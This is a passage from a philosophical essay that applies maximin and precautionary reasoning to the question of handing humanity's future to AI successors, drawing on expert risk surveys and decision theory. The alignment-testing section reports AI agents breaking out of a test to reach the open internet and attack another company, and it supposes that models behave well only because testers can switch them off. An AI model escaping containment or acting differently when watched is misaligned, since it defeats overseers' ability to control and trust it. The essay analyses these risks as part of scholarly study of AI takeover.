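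Hopster answers that multiplying is correct if people fix the outcome at the worst realistic one. Suppose that, after allowing for doubts about the models, scientists expect the North Sea to rise by two metres at most this century. Weaker evidence for the two metres then makes it less likely that such a rise is a real possibility, and the figure already allows for the possibility that things could be even worse. This answer deals with uncertainty about how bad the outcome will be, but it doesn't quite deal with the cancer example, where the outcome is fixed and the doubt is about its probability.

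There is a simpler answer to the cancer example. The multiplication leaves out the 99 per cent probability that the estimate is wrong. If the probability of cancer would then be one in 10,000, the overall probability is:

0.01 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.99 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1/10,000

Doubt about a reassuring estimate now makes the danger look greater, as it should. Hopster mentions a similar point by the philosopher Toby Ord and colleagues, that the probability of a flaw in an analysis may be much larger than the probability the analysis gives. Often nobody can say how likely the harm would be if the estimate were wrong, so the calculation yields only a range.

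People can therefore use a threshold without exact probabilities, but they need some idea of what the probabilities are. If an outcome's whole probability range lies below the threshold, they can ignore the outcome, and if the whole range lies above it, they can't. If the range straddles the threshold, Hopster's practice of taking the upper end makes the outcome count. But that practice fails when nobody knows anything about the outcome. Its probability could then be anything from 0 to 1, so the upper end is always above the threshold and any imagined outcome would count. A threshold is useful for excluding outcomes, but an outcome can count only if there is some positive evidence that it could happen.

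Hopster lists several factors that bear on this: whether scientists understand the mechanism, whether independent lines of evidence agree, how far experts agree and how good their grounds are, whether the system is prone to surprises, and whether anything similar has happened before. He thinks the fear that 5G networks will ruin people's health fails because it seems to have no credible scientific basis. The case of AI successors is weak on precedent, since nobody has yet handed over a civilisation.

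Even with a good threshold, an outcome just above it can settle a maximin decision, while one just below it has no effect. Critics have raised this problem for precautionary principles generally. Hopster replies that the threshold may be vague but has clear cases on both sides, and that his version of the principle uses all the evidence about probabilities. His version also requires precautions to be proportionate to the threat. Gardiner's does not, so the problem is more serious for him.

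People may also disagree about how much evidence to ask for. Hopster allows them to accept less evidence for a worse catastrophe, once it has passed the minimum test. Carter and Peterson ask who decides how bad the catastrophe is. In 2012 a $15 million highway project in Texas stopped for several weeks because a spider thought to be extinct turned up on the site, and environmentalists and construction workers differed profoundly over how much its loss would matter. The disagreement about succession is wider. Sutton, who sees nothing sacred in human DNA, would presumably want much stronger evidence than Bengio that a handover could cause human extinction before giving it up.

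### Objections to the principle

Thalos (2009), in *There is no core to precaution*, denies that any single rule captures precaution. She describes a handful of practices from navigation, each suited to a different stage between facing a problem and resolving it, and argues that together they match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does. She also thinks it makes no sense to rank precautions from weak to strong, as Gardiner does to place his own in the middle. For example, a captain in fog might slow down, post a lookout and keep well away from the coast, and it would be odd to ask which precaution was the strongest.

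Gardiner could drop the word "core" and lose little, because maximin may be reasonable under his four conditions even if precaution includes much else. Thalos's objection matters more for anyone who would go straight from those conditions to a verdict on AI. Maximin is a rule for choosing among the options people already have, while a captain who slows down gains time to find better ones. A staged handover, with tests between the steps, is a precaution like the captain's.

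Bognar (2011), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy?*, agrees that it is sensible to try to avoid the worst climate outcomes, but proposes a different principle, drawn from prioritarianism, the moral view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A simple model of this view counts each level of welfare as its square root. A policy that keeps everyone at 25 then scores 5. A gamble with equal chances of 64 and 1 scores 4.5, the average of 8 and 1, so a prioritarian would refuse it even though its average welfare is higher, at 32.5. If the 64 were 100, the gamble would score 5.5 and the prioritarian would take it. Maximin would still reject it, because its worst outcome, 1, is below 25.

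Prioritarianism is more plausible than maximin where large gains matter, but Gardiner doesn't recommend maximin in those cases. If people care little about anything above 25, then 100 is hardly better for them than 64, so a prioritarian who accounted for this would refuse both gambles. The calculation also relied on equal chances. Without probabilities, a prioritarian has no way to average the outcomes and needs a further rule, which might be maximin.

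Clarke accepts that Gardiner's principle escapes the paradox of strong principles, but thinks it rarely applies as a result. He finds the condition about gains the most limiting, and illustrates this with the dispute over genetically modified crops. Supporters say the crops could secure the world's food supply. Opponents, who often appeal to precaution, also care about the food supply, so the condition seems to fail. They argue that the crops are unlikely to secure it and that it could be secured by other means. Gardiner interprets both arguments as claims that the condition about gains holds after all. Clarke finds this highly implausible, because opponents would hardly put such effort into arguing about something they cared little about.

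Gardiner's condition concerns gains above the guaranteed minimum, and he seems to be right that one of the two arguments bears on it. If people can reliably secure the food supply without the crops, it is already part of that minimum, and the crops add little to it however much everyone cares about food. The other argument, that the crops are unlikely to work, has no bearing on the condition, because an improbable gain can still matter enormously. With AI, similarly, the gains from a handover include what only independent successors could achieve, which for Faggella is nearly everything, but not any cures and wealth that people could reliably get while keeping control.

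Gardiner's principle applies only to decisions that meet its conditions. This narrowness will mainly disappoint people who wanted one rule for all of environmental policy. Someone with a single decision to make only needs to know whether that decision meets the conditions. If handing the future to AI successors failed one of them, it might still be a terrible idea, but the case against it would have to rest on some other rule.

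## The first condition: are there usable probabilities about AI successors?

Good successors, the circumstance c1 in the table about AI successors, would have to meet three requirements. They would have to be conscious, their values would have to be good, and those values would have to last. Different evidence bears on each requirement, and the probability of good successors (p1) is a product:

p1 = P(conscious) × P(good values, if conscious) × P(values last, if conscious and good)

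Multiplying the three factors widens the uncertainty. If we know only that each lies between 0.3 and 0.9, p1 could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.73. That range is too wide to show whether p1 exceeds the probability of cruel successors (p3) by enough for expected utility to favour a handover.

### Would the successors be conscious?

To support a probability that a machine is conscious, people would need a theory of which processes in human and animal brains involve experience, and a way to look for those processes, or equivalent ones, in the machine. On some theories, the right kind of information processing is enough for consciousness, while on others only living things can be conscious, so the same machine can count as conscious on one theory and not on another. Asking the machine doesn't settle whether it is conscious, because a system trained on human writing learns to describe feelings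 whether or not it has any.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. They define digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median expert thought it 90 per cent likely that digital minds are possible in principle. The median probability that they would be created was 20 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 (reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025) and 65 per cent by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample may overrepresent people who find digital minds especially likely or important.

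These figures are about whether any computer will be conscious, not whether the computers in charge will be. A civilisation could contain conscious machines and still be run by unconscious ones. The 90 per cent figure is more useful than the dates. Anyone who accepts it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that no computer could ever be conscious, in which case every handover to computers leads to c2, where the successors have no experience. For them, the probability of c2 is at least 0.1 before anyone examines a particular system.

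But it is hard to name the facts that make the figure 90 rather than 60. Nor can anyone score the forecasts the way people score election forecasts. The experts expected society to disagree substantially about whether digital minds exist, so people may still be arguing in 2100 about who was right.

### Would their values be good, and would they last?

The evidence about values is better, because people can watch what AI systems do. Developers put a model in situations where it could lie, cheat or get around its restrictions, and record how often it does. They publish such findings in documents like Anthropic's February and August 2026 risk reports, both of which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites.

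Alignment assessments of this kind can support real probabilities. If a model behaves well in all of 3,000 independent trials, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than about one in 1,000 trials of the same sort. But ruling a civilisation differs from these trials. The successors would be later and more capable systems, and they would have a power that no tester can grant, because a tester can always end the test. A model might behave well in tests because people can switch it off.

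Tests can also surprise the people who run them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, without the researchers in charge knowing. According to Insider.gr's Greek summary of Bloomberg's reporting, hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. OpenAI says its newer model, Astra, is safer than earlier ones, but an analyst at Bloomberg Economics says it may also be less transparent. If so, its good test results would be harder to interpret.

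Even an excellent assessment would give little information about the next thousand years. Suppose the successors' values have the same small chance of going bad every year. For a 90 per cent chance that the values last 1,000 years, the yearly chance must be no more than about one in 9,500. Establishing this by observation, with the same 95 per cent confidence, would take about 28,500 years of operation without a failure. Developers could run 28,500 copies for a year each, but they would learn only how the values hold up in the first year, and the copies might share a flaw that appears later. A well-understood mechanism would be better evidence than a long record. A proof that the successors would keep their values through every change they made to themselves would remove the need to wait, but no one has such a proof for systems that keep learning and designing new versions of themselves.

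### What researchers estimate

People who want a probability usually ask experts for one. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The respondents answered in December 2024, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, reports their answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to an audience at Harvard. Individual researchers have also given estimates, some of which appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) and in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

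| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 (1,321 answers to this question) | Future AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 (1,580 respondents in all) | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same, with a note about "unimpeded" development | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
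| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning | AI kills all humans within a decade | 10% is not unreasonable |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Human extinction, with no date given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI | Human extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Reportedly 70% |

The AI Impacts survey has by far the broadest sample, but it doesn't cover everyone who knows about AI. About 10 per cent of the researchers invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks the survey under-represents staff at the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences and journals it draws on. The doubling of the median may also exaggerate how much opinion changed. Only 51 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or more, so a few lower answers would have pulled the median below 10 per cent, and the mean rose by only 2.1 points.

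Individual estimates of the probability of AI "doom" cover nearly the whole scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from under 0.01 per cent, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Expressed as odds, these differ by a factor of about ten million. The estimates differ partly because "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or something broader, but this is still a very large disagreement among people who have read the same research. Hinton, who finds 10 per cent reasonable, said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

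The survey question has a more serious fault for a decision about succession. It counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe if it is severe enough, and a handover disempowers people permanently by definition. Suppose wise and happy machines replaced humanity with its consent. Faggella would call this a success, but a survey respondent would have to count it as human extinction. The question also covers disasters that involve no handover, such as a takeover. So the 10 per cent figure does not estimate p1 or p3. A chooser needs the probability that successors would be good, or cruel, *if* people put them in charge, and none of these surveys collected estimates of that.

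Experts' forecasts of AI progress have also been unstable. AI Impacts asks respondents when machines will have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people can. Portfolio reports that the answer was 2061 in 2016 and 2059 in 2022, then 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, a shift of 17 years in the last two years. The forecasts' accuracy can't be checked yet because the event hasn't happened, but a forecast that moves so fast was a poor guide either before or after the change. The wording of the question mattered even more than the year. When the 2024 survey asked when all *occupations* could be automated, the date was 2098, 56 years after the date for all tasks, and the researchers don't know why the gap is so large. If experts' figures vary this much on a question about technology, their figures for whether machines would govern well deserve even less trust.

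### Rawls's standard, and rough bounds

Rawls wants usable probabilities to rest on facts or well-supported beliefs, so an expert's sincere opinion is not enough. His example of how hard this standard can be to meet is Germany between 1870 and 1945, which had the economy, technology and educated population that a democracy needs, but not the political will. Someone who knew only that conditions were favourable could not have worked out how likely democracy was. Similarly, knowing that capable companies want to build good successors is not enough to work out how likely they are to succeed.

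By this standard, the probability that an existing model misbehaves in familiar conditions is usable. The probability that future successors would have good values is not, although there is some evidence about it. The probabilities that they would be conscious and that their values would be permanent are even less usable, because nobody agrees on what to look for as a sign of consciousness, and nobody has seen anything comparable to permanent values. Estimating p1 requires the probabilities of good values, consciousness and permanence, so p1 isn't usable either.

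The claim that bad successors are not extremely unlikely has better support. Existing systems sometimes do harmful things that nobody asked for, developers can't yet prove that better systems won't, and about half the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a probability of at least 10 per cent to extinction or something similar. A lower bound of 1 per cent on the probability of successors with bad values seems modest. The bound is less secure for c3, because successors could care nothing for people without creating great and lasting suffering. The experts Caviola and Saad asked were divided over whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall, which suggests that c3 is at least credible.

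A bound like "not below 1 per cent" still leaves Rawls's condition satisfied. If we know only that p3 is at least 0.01, p1 − p3 could be anything from −1 to 0.98, so the expected value of handing over could be anything from −100 to 98. Hubin (1980), in *Minimizing Maximin*, shows why a lower bound even helps the case for caution. He reconstructs Rawls's reasoning as an argument that the cautious option is nearly as good as its rivals in some circumstances and vastly better in the rest. He says this is a good reason to choose it only if the circumstances where it is much better have a non-negligible combined probability. A chooser needs some knowledge of probabilities to claim this, and a well-supported lower bound is enough.

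The condition would fail only if the bounds on the probabilities were tight enough to settle the choice. If people had good evidence that p1 was at least 0.3 and p3 at most 0.1, handing over would be worth at least 20 in the table, against 10 for human control, and they could use expected utility without knowing the exact probabilities. Nobody has such evidence about AI successors. Rawls's first condition therefore largely holds, which is enough for him because he gives it only a minor role.

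### Harsanyi's election bet

Harsanyi would reject the standard itself. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), his review of *A Theory of Justice*, he argues that a rational person can't help using subjective probabilities, at least implicitly. He imagines offering someone a choice of two free bets, one that pays $100 if candidate X wins the next election and one that pays $100 if X loses. Refusing both would be irrational, because some chance of $100 is better than none. Taking the first bet means treating X's chance of winning as at least one half, and taking the second means treating it as at most one half.

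The example relies on a theorem of Bayesian decision theory. If a person's choices satisfy a few postulates, the person acts as if maximizing expected utility with some set of subjective probabilities. One postulate is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Another is that a chance at a better prize is worth more than the same chance at a worse one. Harsanyi says the rest are more technical but equally compelling.

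He concludes that people who follow maximin don't avoid probabilities either. They act as if the worst possibility had a probability of one, or nearly one, and they are responsible for the results if that is a gross overestimate. On this view, people who keep control because "nobody knows the odds" are acting as if successors would almost certainly be terrible.

This is partly right, because people can't avoid a decision by declining to estimate probabilities, and keeping control is itself a decision with consequences. Harsanyi also uses the point against Rawls's claim that maximin is easier to justify to one's descendants. Descendants who were not among the worst off, he says, could complain that their ancestors gave the worst off too much priority. Descendants with modest lives under human control could likewise complain that their ancestors turned down something far better.

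But the election bet establishes less than Harsanyi needs. It shows only whether a person leans above or below one half, and it shows nothing if the person picks at random. A probability that describes one person's behaviour also doesn't give other people a reason to accept it. If LeCun and Yampolskiy each bet on AI according to their own estimates, Harsanyi could infer both estimates from their bets, but neither man could use his estimate to justify a handover, or a refusal, to the other. Rawls's standard concerns what the parties can justify, so it can exclude a probability that someone actually holds.

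Harsanyi fills the gap by assigning equal probabilities. This has some appeal in the original position, because a society has a definite number of members and each party can suppose an equal chance of being any of them. AI succession has no definite list of circumstances. If c1, c2 and c3 are equally probable, handing over is worth 0 and people should keep control. But if we split c1 into two circumstances, according to whether humans survive beside the good successors, each of the four circumstances gets a probability of a quarter. Then p1 is 0.5 and p3 is 0.25, so handing over is worth 25 and people should do it, even though they have learned nothing new. Hubin regards contradictions of this kind as the conclusive reason to reject the rule of equal probabilities.

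### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described bets in which people don't act as if they had probabilities at all. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. When the choice is between $100 for drawing red and $100 for drawing black, most people choose red. When it is between $100 for "red or yellow" and $100 for "black or yellow", most choose "black or yellow", so each time they take the bet whose chances they know.

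No single probability fits both choices. Write b for the probability of black, so that yellow has 2/3 − b. Then:

- Choosing red over black requires 1/3 > b.
- Choosing "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" requires 2/3 > 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which means b > 1/3.

A follower of Harsanyi can answer that these people are making a mistake. The second pair of bets just adds the same prize for yellow to both bets in the first pair, so it shouldn't change which one people prefer. This principle is one of the theory's more technical postulates. Ellsberg replied that many people, including some who knew the theory, kept to their choices after thinking it over. He had no proof that they were rational. But the two postulates Harsanyi spells out don't rule out these choices, so his claim that people "cannot help" acting on probabilities depends on a further postulate that many reflective people violate.

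A simpler urn tests his claim about maximin. Suppose every ball is red or black, in unknown proportions, and a person can choose to receive $100 if a drawn ball is red, $100 if it is black, or $1 for certain. Maximin selects the dollar, because either bet might pay nothing. But no probabilities give the dollar the highest expected gain. At least one color has a probability of 50% or more, so betting on it has an expected gain of at least $50. A person who takes the dollar is not acting as if one bad possibility were nearly certain, because they would have to think red was nearly certain when considering the bet on black, and black was nearly certain when considering the bet on red.

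Harsanyi's description of maximin is therefore wrong as a general claim, but the example is hardly a reason to adopt the rule, since turning down both bets for a dollar is foolish.

People can also choose cautiously while using whatever evidence they have. For each option, they work out the expected value under every probability they can't exclude, and then pick the option whose lowest expected value is highest. This rule produces the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn. It also avoids the foolish choice of taking the dollar if people know a little more about the simpler urn. If they know that between a third and two thirds of the balls are red, each bet has an expected value of at least $33, so they turn down the dollar.

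For the person who could say only that p1 was between 0.3 and 0.6 and p3 between 0.1 and 0.3, the lowest expected value of handing over is 0. This is below the 10 for human control, so this rule favours keeping control, even though p3 is at most 0.3. People can therefore refuse a handover out of caution without acting as if cruel successors were nearly certain.

### Outcomes that nobody has listed

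We know less about the possible outcomes of handing the future to AI successors than about drawing from an urn, where we at least know which colours might come out. Hinton gave several ways in which AI might kill everyone and added that there were "countless other ways". Maximin ranks each option by its worst outcome, so if that outcome isn't on the list, it will rank the option by the wrong one.

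Maximizing expected utility works no better. Suppose people assign a probability of just 1 per cent to circumstances they haven't thought of, and the value of handing over in those circumstances could be anything from −10,000 to 10,000. Those circumstances could then raise or lower the expected value of a handover by up to 100, as much as the best entry in the table. Nobody could defend a narrower range with evidence, because the evidence would have to be about circumstances no one has described.

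For maximin the damage is more one-sided, because adding an outcome to an option can lower its worst value or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Once great and lasting suffering is on the list for a handover, no discovery about successors can improve that option's position unless it shows that c3 was never realistic. But an unimagined outcome of human control that was worse than −100 would reverse maximin's ranking. So people can use the rule without a complete list of what successors might do, as long as they have good grounds to think that human control could not end even worse.

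Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic doesn't supply those grounds. It excludes outcomes for which there is no positive evidence, and nobody can produce evidence for an outcome they haven't thought of. But treating every unlisted outcome as unrealistic would be complacent after a year in which researchers learned that their own test had turned into an attack on another company. There was good reason to expect surprises from AI agents, and little evidence of how bad they would be.

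People who keep control can respond when something unforeseen happens, unless it disables or kills them first. After a permanent handover, only the successors could respond. This is a reason to favour human control or a staged handover, but it rests on the value of being able to correct mistakes and doesn't depend on comparing worst outcomes.

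## The second condition: a secure minimum and little concern for more

In the table about AI successors, continued human control is worth 10 in every circumstance and good successors are worth 100. Assigning 10 throughout assumes that keeping control secures a decent minimum, and assigning 100 assumes that people have reason to want far more than that. Rawls's second condition holds only if the first assumption is roughly right and the second is wrong.

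### What human control could lead to

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that refusing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would not make people safe. Critics often compare building it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who is also in danger without surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and humanity faces some risk of permanent ruin, which Bostrom expects to grow as powerful technologies other than AI arrive.

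Even a small yearly risk makes a minimum insecure if the minimum has to last. If civilisation has a one in 1,000 chance of ending each year, it has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a millennium. To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving the millennium, it would need a yearly risk of no more than about one in 9,500, the same limit as for successors' values. Someone who rejects a handover because nobody can show that machines would stay good for a thousand years can't just assume that people would stay safe for that long.

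The risk might not stay constant, though. Bostrom summarises a 2020 argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. If so, the yearly risk would fall once humanity got through this period, and a long human future would be much more secure than if the risk stayed constant.

A lasting tyranny is a different danger, because humans would survive it and one of them would still have the final say. Dictatorships have often ended because the dictator died, lost a war or lost the loyalty of the soldiers and officials who carried out orders. Obedient machines in those roles would never rebel, and a world government would have no foreign enemy to lose to. Bentham's Bulldog worries that companies or governments will build AIs to promote their own narrow interests, and treats this as a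 danger of handoff, but a tyrant could use AI in the same way while keeping control of it.

Keeping humans in charge permanently might even make tyranny more likely. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would take a great deal of top-down coordination, because AIs would make decisions so much better than humans that people would keep turning to them. Any authority strong enough to prevent this everywhere would be tempting to seize.

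If humans stay in control, the largest dangers involve digital minds. Bentham's Bulldog expects nearly all future sentient beings to be digital, because if such minds are possible, people could create them in enormous numbers. Bentham's Bulldog quotes the philosopher Evan Williams's challenge to name one society, other than our own, that did not oppress people for some irrelevant trait, fight unnecessary wars or routinely torture people, and argues that it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error. Most people have never considered whether the suffering of wild animals matters, and they could neglect digital minds just as thoughtlessly.

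People could avoid this by not creating digital minds, and perhaps no computer can be conscious. But history provides much better evidence about how cruel people can be than anyone now has about how cruel AI successors would be.

People who kept control while building ever more powerful AI could still lose it in a takeover. A takeover by cruel AIs would leave the same world as a handover to them, so the worst outcome of this kind of human control is as bad as the worst outcome of succession. To rule out a takeover, people would have to stop building systems capable of one, and they would then lose whatever those systems could have done about the 170,000 deaths a day.

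### A fourth circumstance

The row of 10s leaves all of this out. Suppose we add a fourth circumstance, c4, in which people would cause a lasting catastrophe if they kept control, while the successors would be good. The table below gives three versions of c4, which differ only in how bad the catastrophe is.

| | c1: conscious and good | c2: no experience | c3: great and lasting suffering | c4: good successors, human catastrophe | Worst outcome |
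|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over | 100 | 0 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| Human control, first version | 10 | 10 | 10 | −50 | −50 |
| Human control, second version | 10 | 10 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| Human control, third version | 10 | 10 | 10 | −150 | −150 |

In the first version, maximin still favours keeping control, because −50 is better than −100. But that choice now guarantees only −50, which nobody would find satisfactory, so Rawls's second condition fails. Hubin points out that choosing by maximin doesn't improve the outcome of any option. Rawls could assume that resources in his imagined society were only moderately scarce, so that some way of sharing them would give everyone enough. Nothing comparable ensures that either keeping control or handing it to AI has an acceptable worst case.

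The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a smaller example of the same problem, from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and people can treat it with iron acetate. The treatment might save the lake, be unnecessary or fail, but in every case it harms the animals that drink there. If the lake's death is worth −12 and the harm to animals −5, the worst outcome of treatment is −17 and the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12. Maximin therefore favours doing nothing, which guarantees only that the outcome will be no worse than a dead lake.

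Minimax regret favours treating the lake, because the largest possible regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it. It also disagrees with maximin in the first version of c4, where keeping control risks a regret of 150 and handing over risks 110. The two rules agreed by a narrow margin in the original table, but in this version they disagree whenever the human catastrophe is worse than −10.

In the second version, the two options' worst outcomes are tied. Hubin infers from Rawls's theory of distribution that Rawls would break ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes. These are 10 for human control and 0 for handing over, so the tie-break favours keeping control. However, this result depends on how people divide up the circumstances. If they split c4 in two, according to whether the catastrophe is a tyranny or the mistreatment of digital minds, human control has two outcomes worth −100.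 Its second-worst outcome is then −100 rather than 10, so the tie-break favours handing over, even though people have no new information.

In the third version, maximin favours handing over outright. This is hard to defend if c3 is the worst that successors could do, because cruel successors could inflict any suffering that people could inflict with obedient machines. The worst case of human control could then be as bad as the worst case of handing over, but no worse. Some human catastrophes would also be less bad than −50. On the table's scale, 0 means that nothing of value is left, so a war that quickly killed everyone would score about 0. If that were the worst outcome of human control, human control would no longer offer a secure minimum, but maximin would still favour it.

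Maximin could favour succession in a more believable way. Gardiner's principle counts only realistic outcomes. If tests and proofs one day showed that c3 was not realistic for a particular set of successors, the worst outcome of handing over to them would be 0. A realistic human catastrophe worth −50 would then reverse the recommendation. Human cruelty has a long record, so c4 would be much harder to exclude in the same way.

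Some people think succession could become the safer option. Bentham's Bulldog says that we should not hand off until we are sure we have solved alignment, but makes an exception for cases where "the alternative is worse". On this view, untested successors only have to be less dangerous than what people would otherwise do.

Delaying a handover can be better even when the risk of human catastrophe is serious. Bostrom summarises a 2021 model by Binder that weighs the background risk of waiting against the one-off risk of the transition to superintelligence. In this model, people should wait until the yearly proportional improvement in safety equals the yearly background risk, either because progress has slowed or because the risk has risen. For example, they should wait if the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and another year of research would raise the chance of a successful handover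 from 80 to 81 per cent, an improvement of 1.25 per cent.

### How much succession could add

Even if keeping human control secured an acceptable minimum, the condition could still fail because the possible gains are too large to ignore. Bentham's Bulldog distinguishes three futures. In the best, people or AIs use the world's resources according to the correct moral values. In the second, they follow a compromise among reasonable values. In the third, as today, nobody directs most resources towards any moral goal. Bentham's Bulldog expects human control to lead to the third future, and guesses that each future is worth less than a tenth as much as the one before, which makes the third worth less than a hundredth as much as the best.

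The gaps are so large partly because moral theories disagree about what to do with the resources of space. On the total view, a population is better the more welfare it contains. On a critical-level view, an extra happy life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5, and compare a trillion lives with a welfare of 1 each to ten billion lives with a welfare of 50 each:

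- Total view: 1 trillion against 500 billion, so the larger population is better.
- Critical-level view: −4 trillion against 450 billion, so the larger population is terrible.

A civilisation that chose the wrong theory could lose nearly all the value it might have had, or do actual harm. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people would find the right theory, or follow it if wise AIs told them what it was. People already spend little time working out how to do the most good, and often do things they believe to be wrong. Bentham's Bulldog therefore doesn't think it would be enough for AIs to advise human rulers.

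But the example also gives a reason for caution, because successors who efficiently followed a mistaken theory could turn all their resources into something bad, whereas people who follow no theory waste most of theirs. The essay's answer is that highly capable philosophical AIs would be less likely to make such mistakes. That would make good successors more probable, but it wouldn't make the mistakes any less harmful.

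Bostrom finds large gains without counting future generations at all. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it immediately rather than never increases life expectancy when:

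(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 0.97

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the acceptable risk would still be one in three. These results depend on how much people value the extra years. Suppose each year beyond the first 40 were worth a hundredth as much as an earlier one. The 1,400 years would then count as 53.6, and the acceptable risk would fall from 97 to about 25 per cent. If the later years were worth a thousandth as much, the acceptable risk would be about 3 per cent.

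In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and thinks the race to superintelligence affects his own chances of reaching 65. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom appears to have replied that he would not endorse counting only existing people as his overall view, but thinks it may be part of a better one.

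Bostrom is also writing about whether to build superintelligence, and people might build it while keeping the final say. If a superintelligence under human control could cure ageing, the longer lives would be part of the human future and would raise its value above 10. The gains he describes count in favour of succession only if people couldn't control a superintelligence and had to choose between handing over the future and doing without superintelligence.

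Vast gains can also be a reason for patience. Bostrom notes his 2003 finding that, if we count future generations, even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of permanent ruin. Suppose each million years of delay loses a thousandth of the value that a good future could have. If waiting a million years raised the chance of a good future from 50 to 51 per cent, the expected value would still rise from 0.5 to about 0.51 of the maximum. Someone who believes the gains are enormous should therefore be very reluctant to risk them on successors that more time could improve.

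### Whether a good human future is enough

Many people don't want enormous gains. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that human preferences generally give little weight to using a significant share of the universe, and that ordinary morality mostly concerns what happens on and around Earth. *A Theory of Justice* words the condition in terms of what the chooser cares about, so most people may meet this part of it. Econlib asks whether such assumptions hold for rational people in general or only in a special case. The question matters here because people who don't desire a better future may not have thought about it.

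Someone who thinks a good human future is enough can't leave the 100 in the table, since the entries are supposed to measure what each outcome is worth. Hubin makes a similar point about Rawls. People can care less and less about extra money, but it is contradictory to say this of utility, which already measures how much they care. A defender of maximin would have to replace the 100 with something like 11 to express indifference to the gains. Maximising expected utility would then also mean choosing the steady 10, unless good successors were more than 90 per cent likely.

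Hubin works out that the value of extra goods would have to fall so quickly that each increase above the minimum is worth at least as much as all later increases put together. Even unlimited goods would then add little. He finds this implausible because most Americans, though already well above any reasonable minimum, don't regard a $5,000 raise as only trivially better than a $500 raise. Applied to the future of humanity, the assumption would mean that the first good century above the minimum was worth at least as much as all later centuries combined.

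A defender could set the minimum so high that anything more would be trivial. Hubin replies that nobody could then guarantee it. The level would also vary with people's aims, because someone who wants to win the America's Cup needs far more than a scholar does. Cautious parties who didn't know their own aims would have to allow for the most demanding ones. The same dilemma arises with AI. A human future that lasted for millions of years, free of disease and war, might be so good that more hardly mattered, but keeping control doesn't guarantee it. Bare survival would be easier to secure, though still not certain, and people would have reason to want much more.

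In his reply to Rawls's critics, which cites the political philosophers Brian Barry and Allen Buchanan, Kaufman argues that the minimum isn't an amount of all-purpose goods. If he's right, Hubin's point about raises may not apply. If the minimum is people's standing as free and equal citizens, they either have it or they don't, and no one can have a hundred times as much of it as everyone else.

This helps the case for human control, since any handover takes away people's final say and so may put them below the minimum, however pleasant their lives are. Even the outcome valued at 100 in c1 would then include a serious loss. Bentham's Bulldog responds that voting may be valuable only for the decisions it produces. We don't let children vote, and we don't ask the public to choose cancer treatments.

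The essay's stronger reply is that if digital minds became numerous and had equal political rights, they would make nearly all the decisions, so people could keep control only by denying them those rights. Anyone who includes free and equal citizenship in the minimum, and thinks digital minds are owed it, must then conclude that human control leaves most of the population below the minimum. People could avoid this conflict by never creating such minds, but a human government would have to enforce that restriction as well.

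### Securing the minimum first

People who can secure the minimum don't have to ignore everything above it. The philosopher R. M. Hare proposed a principle that guarantees everyone the required minimum and then maximizes utility. Hubin illustrates how this differs from maximin with one option that yields 5, 6 or 8 in three circumstances, and another that yields 4, 22 or 36. Maximin favours the first. But if 4 meets the minimum, it is hard to see why anyone should give up the chance of 22 or 36 to raise the worst outcome from 4 to 5.

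Pomona College's *What About a Social Minimum?*, a page for a philosophy course, describes a related objection by Jeremy Waldron. Rawls argued that people couldn't be sure of keeping their commitment to utilitarianism if they lost out under it. Waldron objects that if utilitarianism came with a guaranteed minimum, fear of losing would give them no reason to prefer Rawls's principles.

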